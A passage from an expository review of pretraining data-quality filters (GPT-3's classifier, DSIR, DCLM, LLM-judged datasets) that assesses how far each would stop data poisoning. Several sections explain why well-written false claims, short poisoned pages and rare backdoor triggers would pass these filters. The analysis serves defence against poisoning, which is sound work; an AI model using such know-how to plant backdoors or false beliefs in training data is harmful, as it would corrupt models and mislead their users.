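OpenAI did not publish its classifier, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt it from its description for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). Their positive examples were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, OpenWebText and Books3, a large collection of books. The negative examples were 240 million words from the September 2019 Common Crawl. They tried 100 combinations of settings, and the best one counted pairs of words as well as single words. The final classifier was 91.7% accurate on held-out text. The copy is close but not exact, because the original reference corpora were not public either.

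The group then needed writing that varied in topic and social background but belonged to one genre. They collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 American high school newspapers published between 2010 and 2019, and used each school's address to look up census data on its area. The sample is not random because it includes only schools that used a particular website template.

School articles scored lower than professional news, as expected from a filter trained partly on professional news. A question-and-answer piece with a graduating student scored 0.001, while a report on Nike's advertising campaign with the American football player Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99. OpenAI's rule would have given the first a 0.2% chance of being kept and the second a 91% chance.

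Topic had a large effect even within one type of article. In a regression on 10,000 opinion pieces, articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Each doubling in length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5. Together, the topics, pronouns and length explained about a third of the variation in scores.

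The group then compared the average scores of 968 schools. Larger schools and those in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. With the other factors held constant, a doubling of local home values went with a score one percentage point higher, as did 17 more adults with degrees per hundred. Going from an entirely rural county to an entirely urban one added about 7 points. Because the Pareto rule magnifies differences in score, an extra 7 points would raise the chance of being kept by 40–50% for a page that scores between 0.2 and 0.5.

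The link to wealth is weaker than the links to education and school size. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added each school's racial make-up to the regression. When they instead added the Republican share of the 2016 vote, neither home values nor the rural share remained significant, though both are closely tied to how an area votes. In the main analysis, all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The filter clearly favoured writing from some communities, but it is less clear which features of those communities mattered.

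### Factuality, essays and prizes

Gururangan and colleagues compared the scores with other standards of quality, and the results matter more for a defence against poison. They first scored 9,900 news articles from sources that an existing list rated as factually reliable and 7,700 from sources it rated as unreliable. A filter that responded to accuracy should have scored the first group higher, but the two sets of scores had almost the same distribution. The researchers found no significant difference using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions (*p* = 0.085).

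The failure to find a difference is informative here because the samples were large. With this many articles, a *p*-value of 0.085 corresponds to a gap of at most about two percentage points between the survival rates of reliable and unreliable articles in these samples, wherever a developer placed the cut-off. The same limit applies to the Pareto rule, because its survival rate rises steadily with the score.

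The ratings apply to whole outlets, however, and an unreliable outlet may publish many accurate stories. Individual articles show more directly that blatant falsehoods could score very well. One article with a score of 0.93 claimed that the German government was starving unvaccinated people by having shops refuse to sell them food. Another, with a score of 0.98, opened with official birth statistics and then suggested that the COVID-19 pandemic was a government deception. OpenAI's rule would have kept pages with these scores 54% and 84% of the time. Two chosen examples can't show how common such cases are.

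The second comparison used 12,100 essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language, each marked by human examiners. The marks correlated only weakly with the quality scores (0.12), which depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored 0.74 on average, while essays on whether students should learn ideas rather than facts scored 0.04. An essay scoring 0.74 would be about 50 times as likely to pass the filter as one scoring 0.04.

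Literary prizes gave a similar result. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, the filter scored non-fiction and novels higher than poetry and plays. It also scored amateur fan fiction higher than the prize-winning poetry and plays. The researchers acknowledge that each of these standards has its own biases, but a measure of general quality ought to agree reasonably well with at least one of them.

If the score is unrelated to accuracy, the filter is as likely to keep a false article as a true one in the same style. It also removes most of the rest of the crawl, so newspaper-style articles, including the false ones, make up a larger share of the training data than they did of the web.

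This matters most for poison meant to manipulate beliefs, because the filter may have favoured its likely subjects, such as products and political candidates. In Gururangan's data, the highest-scoring topic among opinion pieces was a presidential election, and the highest-scoring essay question was about product advertisements. Student writing is a poor stand-in for planted text, and Gururangan's group did not test any poison. But if the pattern holds more widely, false claims about candidates or products could have survived the filter more often than honest pages on many everyday subjects.

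## DSIR: resampling the web to match a target corpus

GPT-3's filter favoured pages with high individual scores, but it did not ensure that the pages it kept resembled the reference corpora as a group. If the classifier gave its highest scores to political news, for example, the filtered crawl could contain far more political news than Wikipedia and books do. In *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) proposed Data Selection with Importance Resampling (DSIR), which picks pages so that their combined word frequencies match those of a target reference corpus.

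DSIR matches only the frequencies of words and word pairs in the target corpus, so a page can match those frequencies and still make false claims. This limits its similarity to semi-verified learning, in which the learner should recover the distribution that the verified points represent.

### Scoring a page by its word counts

Importance resampling is an old statistical technique for turning a sample from one distribution into a sample from another. It draws each item with a probability proportional to how many times more likely the item is under the second distribution than under the first. Almost every text document is unique, so nobody can estimate the probability of a whole document directly. DSIR instead reduces each document to a list of counts and compares only the counts.

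DSIR lowercases the document, lists every word and every pair of neighbouring words, and hashes each entry into one of 10,000 buckets. This turns the document into 10,000 counts, *z*₁ to *z*₁₀₀₀₀, one per bucket. As in GPT-3's filter, unrelated entries can share a bucket.

The program then does the same for a large sample of target text. Let *p*ⱼ be the share of the target's entries that fall into bucket *j*, and *q*ⱼ the corresponding share for the raw web (some later papers swap the letters). DSIR treats a document as if its author had drawn every entry independently, so the document's probability under the target is the product of *p*ⱼ raised to the power *z*ⱼ over all buckets. The document's weight *w* is the likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is a simple sum:

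log *w* = Σ *z*ⱼ log(*p*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ).

An entry raises the weight if its bucket is more common in the target than on the web, and lowers it if the bucket is less common.

Suppose the web contained only four expressions, each with its own bucket.

| Expression | Share of target (*p*) | Share of raw web (*q*) | log(*p*/*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "century" | 0.4 | 0.1 | +1.39 |
| "river" | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.41 |
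| "I" | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.41 |
| "click" | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.39 |

A history page with "century" twice and "river" and "I" once each has a log weight of 2.77, so its weight is 16. A travel diary with "river" twice and "I" twice has a log weight of 0 and a weight of 1. An advertisement with "river" and "I" once each and "click" twice has a weight of 1/16. If DSIR drew one of the three, it would pick the history page 94% of the time, the diary 6% and the advertisement 0.4%.

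### Drawing without replacement

Drawing millions of documents one after another would be slow, because the probabilities change after every draw. DSIR instead adds a random number from the standard Gumbel distribution to each log weight and keeps the *k* documents with the highest totals. Using the Gumbel distribution makes this exactly equivalent to drawing *k* documents without replacement in proportion to their weights. About nine in ten of the random numbers lie between −1 and 3. If they are 0.1 for the history page, 3.1 for the diary and 0.5 for the advertisement, the totals are 2.87, 3.10 and −2.27, so the diary ranks first.

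The noise is meant to preserve variety. Xie and colleagues give the example of choosing ten coin flips from a pile that is 90% heads, so that the ten resemble flips of a fair coin. Tails get the higher weight because they are rarer in the pile than in the target, so taking the ten highest weights gives ten tails. In a simulation, resampling came within six percentage points of an even split when the pile held 100 flips, and reached an even split at 500.

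DSIR also takes little compute. In a speed test, it selected 100 million documents from The Pile in 4.5 hours on a single machine with 96 processor cores, and spent nearly all of that time computing weights.

### How well the selected text trains a model

Xie and colleagues first cut The Pile into 1.7 billion pieces of 128 words. They then removed pieces with faults that word counts alone are bad at detecting, such as being very short, repetitive or full of numbers. About half passed.

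The main test used Wikipedia and books as the target. The team drew 96% of the selection from other parts of The Pile, since DSIR might otherwise have selected mostly the target itself. They trained a small BERT model on each selection to fill in masked words, then fine-tuned it on eight of the nine tasks in GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. The model trained on DSIR's selection averaged 82.3, compared with 80.2 for random selection and 79.9 for a GPT-3-style classifier with its random threshold. Xie and colleagues suspect the classifier did badly because a similar one had already filtered The Pile.

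Three quarters of DSIR's gain over random selection came from two of the eight tasks, RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). Scores on both tasks varied by a few points between runs. The random selection came from the unfiltered Pile, so the hand-written rules could account for part of the gain. They probably don't account for all of it, because the classifier's selection passed the same rules and did no better than random.

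Gu, Chen and Li (2025) repeated the comparison on a smaller scale in *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance*. DSIR beat random selection on all six GLUE tasks they tried, but by less than 0.2 points on two of them.

In a second set of experiments, Xie and colleagues used DSIR to choose extra training text for RoBERTa, an existing model, before fine-tuning it on eight classification datasets from computer science, biomedicine, news and reviews. Each dataset's own unlabelled text was the target. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 83.8 with DSIR, 83.5 with text chosen by experts, and 82.6 with random text. DSIR is therefore about as good as the experts, with much less effort. However, when the team used the worst of the eight targets for each dataset instead of its own text, scores fell by 6% on average and by 30% on the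 partisan news dataset.

These experiments also produced the main evidence that it is sensible to match word counts. The team measured the distance between the target and a selected dataset by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *p*ⱼ log(*p*ⱼ/*r*ⱼ), where *r*ⱼ is the share of the selected text's entries in bucket *j*. The divergence is zero when the two sets of frequencies agree. "KL reduction" is how much a method lowers it compared with random selection. Across eight selection methods, the correlation between KL reduction and average F1 was 0.82. With only eight points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.97. Accuracy on these datasets also has little to do with whether the training text was true.

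*DataMan* (2025) reports less favourable results. DSIR with Wikipedia as the target gave an overall perplexity of 13.37 on held-out text from seven sources, worse than the 10.75 from uniform sampling. Perplexity was worse even on Wikipedia itself, at 23.91 compared with 10.29.

### A true article and a falsified copy

Xie and colleagues did not test DSIR on poison, but the formula shows roughly how a planted falsehood would affect a page's weight. A hypothetical 500-word article in the style of an encyclopaedia has, ignoring punctuation, 500 words and 499 pairs of neighbouring words, or 999 counts in total. Replacing a one-word name in the middle with a wrong one changes one word and the two pairs that contain it, and leaves the other 996 counts the same.

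Suppose each entry in the true article adds 0.1 to the log weight on average, for a total of about 100, and the wrong name lowers the contribution of each of the three affected entries by 0.2. The false copy's log weight is then 0.6 lower. This difference is less than half the standard deviation of the Gumbel noise, which is about 1.3, so it would affect the outcome only if the article were already close to the cut-off. The false copy could also get the higher weight, if the target uses the wrong name more often than the right one.

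Swapping two names within a sentence can have even less effect. In the earlier sentence about the Rhine and the Elbe, the swap changes only one of the six word pairs, from "Rhine is" to "Elbe is".

Gibberish changes the weight far more. Replacing the last 200 words of the article with random strings would change 200 words and 200 pairs. If each of these 400 entries subtracted 0.1 instead of adding 0.1, the log weight would drop by 80, over a hundred times as much as with the wrong name. A strict selection would probably reject the page, but its log weight would still be about 20 because the good prose at the start partly offsets the gibberish. Xie and colleagues scored pieces of 128 words separately, so good prose elsewhere on the page would not offset a piece made entirely of gibberish. A wrong name would still change only three of the 255 counts in its piece.

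A single rare string, such as a backdoor trigger, has about as little effect as a name. DSIR has no bucket for unknown words, so it hashes the string into a bucket shared with other strings. The string also doesn't stand out in the pool as a whole. In the speed test, Xie and colleagues estimated the raw pool's frequencies from a billion counts, an average of 100,000 per bucket. If a trigger appeared once in each of 250 poisoned documents, and all of them were in that sample, it would increase the count in an average bucket by 0.25%.

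DSIR is thus likely to penalise pages full of gibberish, but not well-written false claims. Belief manipulation needs only the false claims.

### What matching a distribution guarantees

DSIR has a guarantee that GPT-3's filter lacked. Xie and colleagues prove that if the weights are proportional to the true likelihood ratios, the features of the *k* selected documents follow the target distribution as the raw dataset grows without limit. In practice the weights are estimates, and the assumption that entries are independent makes them too extreme. A page about a river repeats "river" many times, and DSIR counts each repetition as separate evidence. The log weights of long pages can therefore differ by dozens, so the one or two units of noise that DSIR adds hardly change their order. For long pages, DSIR probably behaves much like a rule that keeps the highest-scoring pages.

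Even a perfect match would cover only the features. If one page contains "The First World War began in 1914" and another contains "The Second World War began in 1939", swapping the dates makes both sentences false but doesn't change the total counts of words and neighbouring pairs across the two pages. No pair links "First" to "1914", because they are five words apart. The KL divergence from the target would therefore be the same for the true pages and the false ones.

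Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their features capture only "a superficial word-level overlap", and *CRAFT* (2026), which proposes a different selection method, makes a similar criticism. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) say that a related measure based on single words does not capture syntax or which facts occur together.

Richer features might help. Xie and colleagues tried replacing the word counts with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a neural network that reflect meaning to some extent. The GLUE average was 81.4, better than random selection but below the 82.3 from word counts. Gu's group also tried embeddings, but replaced only 47,000 of DSIR's 1.7 million selected documents, so their result is weak evidence of how well embeddings work. Neither group checked whether embeddings separate true text from false.

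The guarantee also does not help choose between a true document and a false one with the same counts, because both have the same weight.

How many poisoned pages get through depends on how much of the pool a developer keeps. The *Pile* experiments kept a small fraction. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building pretraining datasets, tested DSIR on web data that had already been through a curation pipeline and recommends keeping 95% of it. At that setting, a poisoned page is unlikely to be removed unless it scores lower than nearly all the others. *RedPajama* (2024), an open dataset, includes each document's log ratio against Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, so developers can set their own cut-off.

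### The bias towards short documents

Because the log weight is a sum, it also depends on length. For text typical of the raw web, the average contribution per entry is Σ *q*ⱼ log(*p*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ), which is negative whenever *p* and *q* differ. In the example with four expressions, it is −0.46, so a typical web page with 100 entries would have a log weight of about −46, and one with 1,000 entries about −460. Length raises the weight of pages that closely resemble the target, but most crawled pages are closer to typical web text, so DSIR tends to favor short pages.

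This hardly mattered in the original experiments, where every piece had 128 words, but it matters when developers score whole pages. *LESS* (2024), a paper on choosing fine-tuning data, had already reported that DSIR tends to prefer short sequences. Kim and colleagues measured the consequences by running DSIR on whole documents from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, two datasets of filtered web text. They used the text of seven commonsense and science tests as the target and selected documents until they had 70 billion tokens.

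On DCLM, DSIR kept about 300 million of the 630 million documents, or nearly half, with an average of only about 230 tokens each. Kim's group also tested a filter that ranks each document by how much removing it would change the match between the dataset's word frequencies and the target's. That filter kept 126 million documents, averaging about 1,800 tokens. If a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, the share of documents kept matters more than the share of tokens. DSIR's bias toward short documents would favor short poisoned pages as much as short legitimate ones.

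Kim and colleagues then divided the log weight by the number of entries, so that a document's score is its average log ratio. The table gives accuracy on the seven tests used as the target, and on four others, for models trained on 70 billion tokens from each selection.

| Dataset and model size | Tests | Random | DSIR | Length-normalised DSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, 1.34 billion parameters | Seven targeted | 58.85% | 59.85% | 62.88% |
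| | Four others | 46.57% | 43.79% | 43.91% |
| DCLM, 3.33 billion | Seven targeted | 62.95% | 63.01% | 65.54% |
| | Four others | 48.75% | 46.23% | 48.21% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 1.34 billion | Seven targeted | 59.12% | 60.15% | 60.97% |
| | Four others | 42.60% | 41.14% | 42.22% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 3.33 billion | Seven targeted | 62.80% | 62.77% | 64.24% |
| | Four others | 44.85% | 43.39% | 43.74% |

Ordinary DSIR helped the smaller models by about a point on the targeted tests and did nothing for the larger ones. It did worse than random selection every time on the other four tests. Much of that loss came from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The larger model trained on DCLM scored 65.8% on it with random text, 56.1% with DSIR and 62.1% with the normalised version, so short training documents seem to have been part of the problem.

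Normalising for length improved every average in the table, but the models still did worse than models trained on randomly selected data on the four tests outside the target. The evidence for this variant is weaker, because each of its figures comes from one training run and the others are averages of three. The variant also dropped the random noise and kept the highest-scoring text, so normalising for length may not explain the whole improvement.

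The variant should remove most of the advantage of short pages, poisoned or not. It would not help filter out the 500-word article with the wrong name, because that error would lower the article's average log ratio only from 0.1 to 0.0994.

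## DCLM: instruction data and Reddit answers as the reference corpus

GPT-3's filter and DSIR mostly relied on the assumption that Wikipedia and books were good text to imitate. In 2024 a large group from universities and companies tested that assumption with DCLM (DataComp for Language Models), a testbed that fixes the model and training recipe and varies only the data. *DataComp-LM* reports 416 experiments with it. The resulting filter had an unusual reference corpus, which combined instructions and their answers with explanations that Reddit users had upvoted.

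### How the classifier scores a page

The group started with 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text from 2013 to 2022. It applied the hand-written rules of RefinedWeb, the web dataset behind the Falcon models, then removed duplicates and ran a classifier on what was left.

The classifier learned from 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative examples. Half of the positives came from OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection of instructions and answers, most of which language models wrote. The other half came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each of these paired a question with its top-scoring answer, provided the answer scored at least 5 and the thread had at least three comments. The scores come from votes that any Reddit user can cast, and they are the closest thing to verification in the reference corpus. The negatives were random pages that had already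 passed RefinedWeb's rules, so the classifier learned to tell its reference corpus from reasonably clean English pages rather than from spam.

Like The Pile's filter, this is a fastText classifier. It learns a vector (by default a list of 100 numbers) for each word, and for each of the hash buckets that hold pairs of neighbouring words. To score a page, it averages the vectors of all *N* entries on the page and passes the average to a linear output layer. If *e*(*g*) is the vector of entry *g*, and *u* is the difference between the output weights for the two classes, the score is

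*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*u* · (1/*N*) Σ *e*(*g*ᵢ))).

Moving *u* inside the sum shows that each entry contributes a fixed number, *u* · *e*(*g*), whatever surrounds it. The trained classifier is therefore a list of weights, much like GPT-3's, except that it averages them instead of adding them up. Length alone doesn't affect the score, and a short passage changes a long page's score only slightly. If the weights on a 950-word page average 2, the page scores 0.88. Adding 50 words whose weights average −2 lowers the average to about 1.8 and the score to 0.86.

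The group ranked pages by score and kept the top 10%. Unlike GPT-3's rule, this cut-off involves no randomness, so a poisoned page that scores in the top tenth is always kept. If 250 poisoned pages all score that high, filtering also makes their share of the pages ten times as large.

The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens. It contains many near-copies because the group deduplicated it in 100 separate parts. A different method of finding near-duplicates, run over the whole dataset at once, would have removed 85% of its documents. Training on such a dataset could therefore expose a model to poisoned pages more times than a count of the distinct pages suggests.

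### Choosing the reference corpus by test score

To compare reference corpora, the group trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens from each selection. Its main measure, CORE, averages accuracy over 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. The table also shows accuracy on MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects; guessing scores 25%. The last row comes from a separate comparison with the same training settings.

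| Positive examples | Pages kept | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Reddit answers | Top 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| OpenHermes and Reddit answers | Top 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
| OpenHermes and Reddit answers | Top 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books (close to GPT-3's mix) | Top 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | Top 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 | Top 10% | 34.7 | 25.0% |
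| No classifier | All | 38.3 | 25.4% |

All three traditional reference corpora did worse on CORE than using no classifier. The group explored variation between runs only a little, so a one-point difference may mean little, but the new corpus led the others by 3.5 to 6.3 points. The MMLU scores are too close to guessing to show much. With a better learning rate, the chosen filter raised MMLU from 25.5% to 38.3% and CORE from 39.7 to 44.1.

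DCLM compared the fastText classifier with other filters by training smaller models on the data each one kept. The model trained on fastText's selection scored 30.2 on CORE, compared with 29.0 for filtering by perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia, books and papers, 28.6 for prompting a language model to judge each page, and 27.5 for no quality filter.

The group then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 63.7% on MMLU, compared with 57.1% for MAP-Neo, previously the best model trained on open data. Llama 3 8B scored 66.2% but used 6.6 times as much compute. This was a strong result for 2024, but it wasn't due to the classifier alone. The training data also included code and mathematics, and the model scored only about 52% on MMLU before a final training stage. In that stage, the learning rate fell, mathematics made up 30% of the data, and the web text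 came from the top 7% of pages. Leaked test questions probably don't explain the result, since removing overlaps with MMLU from the training data of a shorter run did not lower its score.

The group also tested mixing Wikipedia, books and other curated sources into web data, as earlier developers had done. This raised CORE for three weaker web datasets but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 for DCLM-Baseline, so the group left those sources out.

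### What the tests could not measure

The group chose the examples, the features and the cut-off by how well the resulting models did on ordinary tests, without considering resistance to poisoning. A backdoor has no effect on a test that lacks its trigger, so a filter that let in 250 backdoored pages would get about the same CORE score as one that removed them all. The full suite of 53 tests includes one with 219 questions on popular misconceptions, but it isn't part of CORE and wouldn't reveal a slanted claim about a particular printer.

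DCLM rejected PageRank, which was arguably the candidate filter with the most to offer against planted pages. PageRank scores a website by the links that lead to it, so a poisoner can't raise the score just by writing better prose, although link farms can raise it at some expense. DCLM divided its web data into fifths by PageRank and trained a model on each. All five did worse than a model trained on a sample of the whole, so dropping PageRank was the right decision by DCLM's own criterion.

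Agreement with human judgment also failed to predict which filter would produce the better model. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors marked 499 pages as good or bad for training, with three verdicts per page. DCLM then measured how often each filter ranked a good page above a bad one. The prompted language model did best at about 82%, yet the model trained on its selection scored only about 28.5 on CORE. The best and worst fastText filters both agreed with the annotators about 73% of the time. The annotators were told to consider a page's usefulness for the tests and for everyday tasks, and to look for harmful content such as vulgar language and personal information. They were not asked to check whether the page was accurate.

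Even the benchmark ranking depends somewhat on the scoring method. A model trained on DCLM-Baseline beat one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a rival dataset, by close to 10 points on MMLU when the evaluation compared the probabilities of the answer letters. When it compared the probabilities of the full answers, the two models did about equally well. This may be because pages that resemble instructions and answers teach a model to handle a test's format as well as its content.

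### Language models as judges

FineWeb-Edu has no reference corpus. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) reports that FineWeb-Edu's developers had Llama 3 score the educational quality of web pages from 0 to 5. A smaller classifier was then trained to predict those scores, so that it could rate the rest of the web with less computation. Models trained on the selected pages matched models trained on 350 billion tokens of unselected text, while using a tenth as many tokens. Nemotron-CC, which *DataComp-LM* lists among the datasets that built on its work, also uses classifiers trained on scores from language models.

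In these datasets, the trusted component is the language model that scores the pages, together with its prompt. In the terms of semi-verified learning, the developer has replaced a fixed sample with a checker that can assess any page on request. This could be an improvement, because a language model can probably identify the Rhine as longer than the Elbe and could give a lower score to a page that claims the opposite.

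But a judge that scores pages for educational value might still give a high score to a clear, well-organised lesson built around a false claim. *DataComp-LM* prompted its own language-model judge to assess whether a page was well structured, offered useful facts, taught open-ended tasks and was free from harmful content, but not whether the facts were right. Even if the judge did penalise falsehoods, the small classifier that does the filtering would have to learn to recognise them from the scores alone. The judge has also learned from web text, some of which an attacker could have poisoned.

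Other recent open datasets also use a reference corpus. Olmo 3's is close to DCLM's, with chatbot conversations added. FineWeb2-HQ, which covers 20 languages, takes its positive examples partly from instruction datasets and partly from translated MMLU questions and a similar set of exams, so its reference corpus includes the kind of test that developers use to judge the resulting model. Turki and colleagues extended this classifier and found that a version trained only on Nordic languages ranked French pages much as a French version did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. They say they cannot tell whether the classifier detects meaning or just formatting that the reference examples share across languages.

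UltraFineWeb, the web data used to train the model in *MiniCPM4* (2025), makes DCLM's approach systematic. Its developers judge the quality of candidate text by how much it raises a nearly finished model's score when added to the last steps of training. They use the results to choose the examples for their classifier.

The two kinds of filter seem to produce similar models. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) extended both the DCLM and the FineWeb-Edu classifier to about 100 languages. They translated about 5 million documents into English, scored the translations with each classifier, and trained a small network to predict each score from the original text. One-billion-parameter models trained on the top 10% of pages averaged between 40.9% and 41.5% over nine benchmarks, and neither classifier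 consistently did better. If this holds for larger models, a developer could choose between the two on other grounds, such as resistance to poisoning, without losing much benchmark performance.

### Training on the unfiltered crawl

All of these filters suit a developer who has more text than compute. Mohri and colleagues studied the opposite case, where compute is ample and text is scarce. They drew random samples of between 670 million and 10 billion tokens from DCLM's pool and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters, often with many passes over the same text. They asked which data gave the lowest loss, regardless of how much compute training took, and measured that loss on held-out text from two filtered web datasets and one synthetic one.

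As compute increased, the unfiltered sample went from the worst dataset to the best, even though none of the text used to measure the loss was raw web text. The result depended heavily on model size, and the smallest model seemed unlikely to do better on unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions, however long it trained. DCLM-Baseline left only about 14 million tokens of a 670-million-token sample, but its small size wasn't the only reason it did worse. When the researchers gave it 100 million tokens, large enough models still did better on the unfiltered text after enough training.

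They then deliberately added junk to the training data. Strings of random letters did little harm to large models. Adding web pages with their words shuffled helped: a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with them than without, except when shuffled text outweighed real text eight to one, and the researchers expected that model to catch up too. They suggest that a large enough model can handle bad data in components that don't interfere with the rest. Consistent with this, the benefit of shuffled text disappeared for the first word of a document, where there is no earlier text to indicate which kind of document it is.

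This is reassuring about junk but not about backdoors, which barely affect a model's average loss.

Mohri and colleagues make an exception for false claims. If the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France appears often enough in the training data, they expect a model to learn it as fact. To see how common such text is, they searched the crawl for keywords from MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini classify the pages they found. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The ratio was similar in biology and genetics, and in world religions the average for contradicting pages was 0.00. The researchers call this a very brief study, and it concerns ordinary errors about well-known subjects. Far fewer accurate pages would contradict a planted claim about an obscure product.

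Their appendix also works out when filtering helps against wrong answers, in a simple model where a language model's answer follows the share of relevant training documents that give it. Let *P* be the share that give the right answer, and let *r* be the survival rate of wrong documents divided by that of right ones. After filtering, the right answer's share is

*P* / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*r*).

With *P* = 0.9, a filter with *r* = 0.5 raises the share to 94.7%, one with *r* = 1 leaves it at 90%, and one with *r* = 2 lowers it to 81.8%. Gururangan's comparison of reliable and unreliable news outlets suggests that *r* was close to 1 for GPT-3's filter, at least for news.

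Developers are unlikely to abandon filters soon because of this study. With a 1-billion-parameter model, training on unfiltered text began to give better results than training on RefinedWeb's selection after about one pass over the smallest sample, but only after about ten over the largest. Two ways of extrapolating to the full pool both put that crossover at around 10³⁰ training operations. Mohri and colleagues put the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶, about 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. They extrapolated only the comparison with RefinedWeb, so the result does not show when the full pool would become better than DCLM-Baseline. They acknowledge that they did not test mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), post-training or synthetic data, among other things. Their samples contained fewer duplicates than the full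 crawl would, and little text written by AI. They still expect filtering to be important when compute is the limiting factor.

Developers could still loosen their filters long before dropping them, which would reduce any incidental protection. If planted pages survived at the same rate as average web text, RefinedWeb's rules alone would let through about 1,300 of 10,000, compared with about 210 for the full DCLM pipeline. Looser filtering would make much less difference for poison that resembles the reference corpus, because most of it would have passed anyway.

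## What the quality score responds to

How much poisoned text passes a filter depends largely on which features of a page make the classifier score it as similar to the reference corpus. One group studied this by training models on pages chosen with different reference corpora and cut-offs. Another used a language model to rewrite 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia while trying to keep the facts the same.

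### An ideal classifier ranks pages by a ratio

In *The Data-Quality Illusion*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) work out what a perfect classifier would do with its two sets of examples. ICML accepted a revised version in 2026 as *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*.

Suppose the classifier learns from equal numbers of documents from the reference corpus and the raw web. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of document *x* under the reference corpus, and *q*(*x*) its probability under the raw web. A random training example is *x* from the reference corpus with probability *p*(*x*)/2, and *x* from the web with probability *q*(*x*)/2. The best possible estimate of the chance that *x* came from the reference corpus is therefore

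*s*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)) = *r*(*x*) / (1 + *r*(*x*)), where *r*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

The score depends only on the likelihood ratio *r* and rises with it, so ranking pages by score gives the same order as ranking them by *r*. Unequal numbers of reference and web examples would change the scores but not the order. A page can get a high score because text like it is common in the reference corpus, or because text like it is rare on the web.

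A made-up example shows how much the text a filter keeps can differ from its reference corpus because of this. Suppose all text is casual chat, explanation or worked solutions to problems. The last three columns show what a filter would keep at different cut-offs if it chose at random among pages with the same ratio.

| Kind of text | Reference corpus | Raw web | Ratio | Top 20% kept | Top 10% kept | Top 1% kept |
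|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Explanation | 40% | 9% | 4.4 | 45% | 90% | 0% |
| Worked solution | 10% | 1% | 10 | 5% | 10% | 100% |

Worked solutions are the rarest kind of text in the reference corpus, but they rank first because they are even rarer on the web. Keeping the top 20% happens to produce a mix of text quite close to the reference corpus. A stricter filter matches it less well, and keeping only the top 10% removes all the chat, which makes up half of the reference corpus.

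DSIR draws pages in proportion to the same ratio, so with a large enough pool it would give back the original 50%, 40% and 10%. A cut-off instead leaves the relative frequencies of the surviving pages as they were on the web. If the filter keeps a fraction *k* of pages, those with a ratio of at least τ, the kept text has the distribution

*q*(*x*)/*k* = *p*(*x*) / (*k* *r*(*x*)) where *r*(*x*) ≥ τ, and zero elsewhere.

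The filter therefore reweights the reference corpus too, and it gives no weight to the kinds of reference text that are too common on the web.

### Higher test scores and worse predictions

To see whether this happens with real data, Nait Saada's group scored web pages from RedPajama-V2, an open dataset of 32 trillion tokens. A small neural network called sBert turned each page into a list of 384 numbers, and a logistic regression on those numbers produced the score. The reference corpora were OpenOrca (3 million answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), KnowledgePile (scientific blogs and papers), openwebmath (web pages on mathematics), DCLM's combination of OpenHermes and Reddit explanations, and ARC-Easy (about 2,250 grade-school multiple-choice questions). ARC-Easy also served as the main test.

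For each reference corpus and cut-off, the group trained a 350-million-parameter model on about 8 billion tokens, without repeating any text. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy. With openwebmath, however, accuracy dipped at the strictest settings, probably because the selected pages had become too specialised. Accuracy was highest when ARC-Easy itself was the reference corpus.

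The group then measured how well the same models predicted text from the reference corpus. For every reference corpus except ARC-Easy, the loss fell and then rose as the filter became stricter. The lowest loss often came from a fairly loose filter, and with OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filtering. If the filter worked by finding text similar to the reference corpus, stricter filtering should have improved predictions of that corpus as well.

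A model that had learned its training text perfectly would have a loss on the reference corpus of

*H*(reference) + KL(reference ‖ filtered text),

where *H* is the entropy of the reference corpus, a constant, and KL is the divergence that Xie and colleagues used to evaluate DSIR. Under this assumption, a rising loss means that the filtered text is moving away from the reference corpus. A 350-million-parameter model is far from perfect, so part of the change may have other causes, such as a narrower range of training text. But every model had the same size and training budget, and the curve has the shape that the ratio predicts.

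### The part of the reference corpus that gets lost

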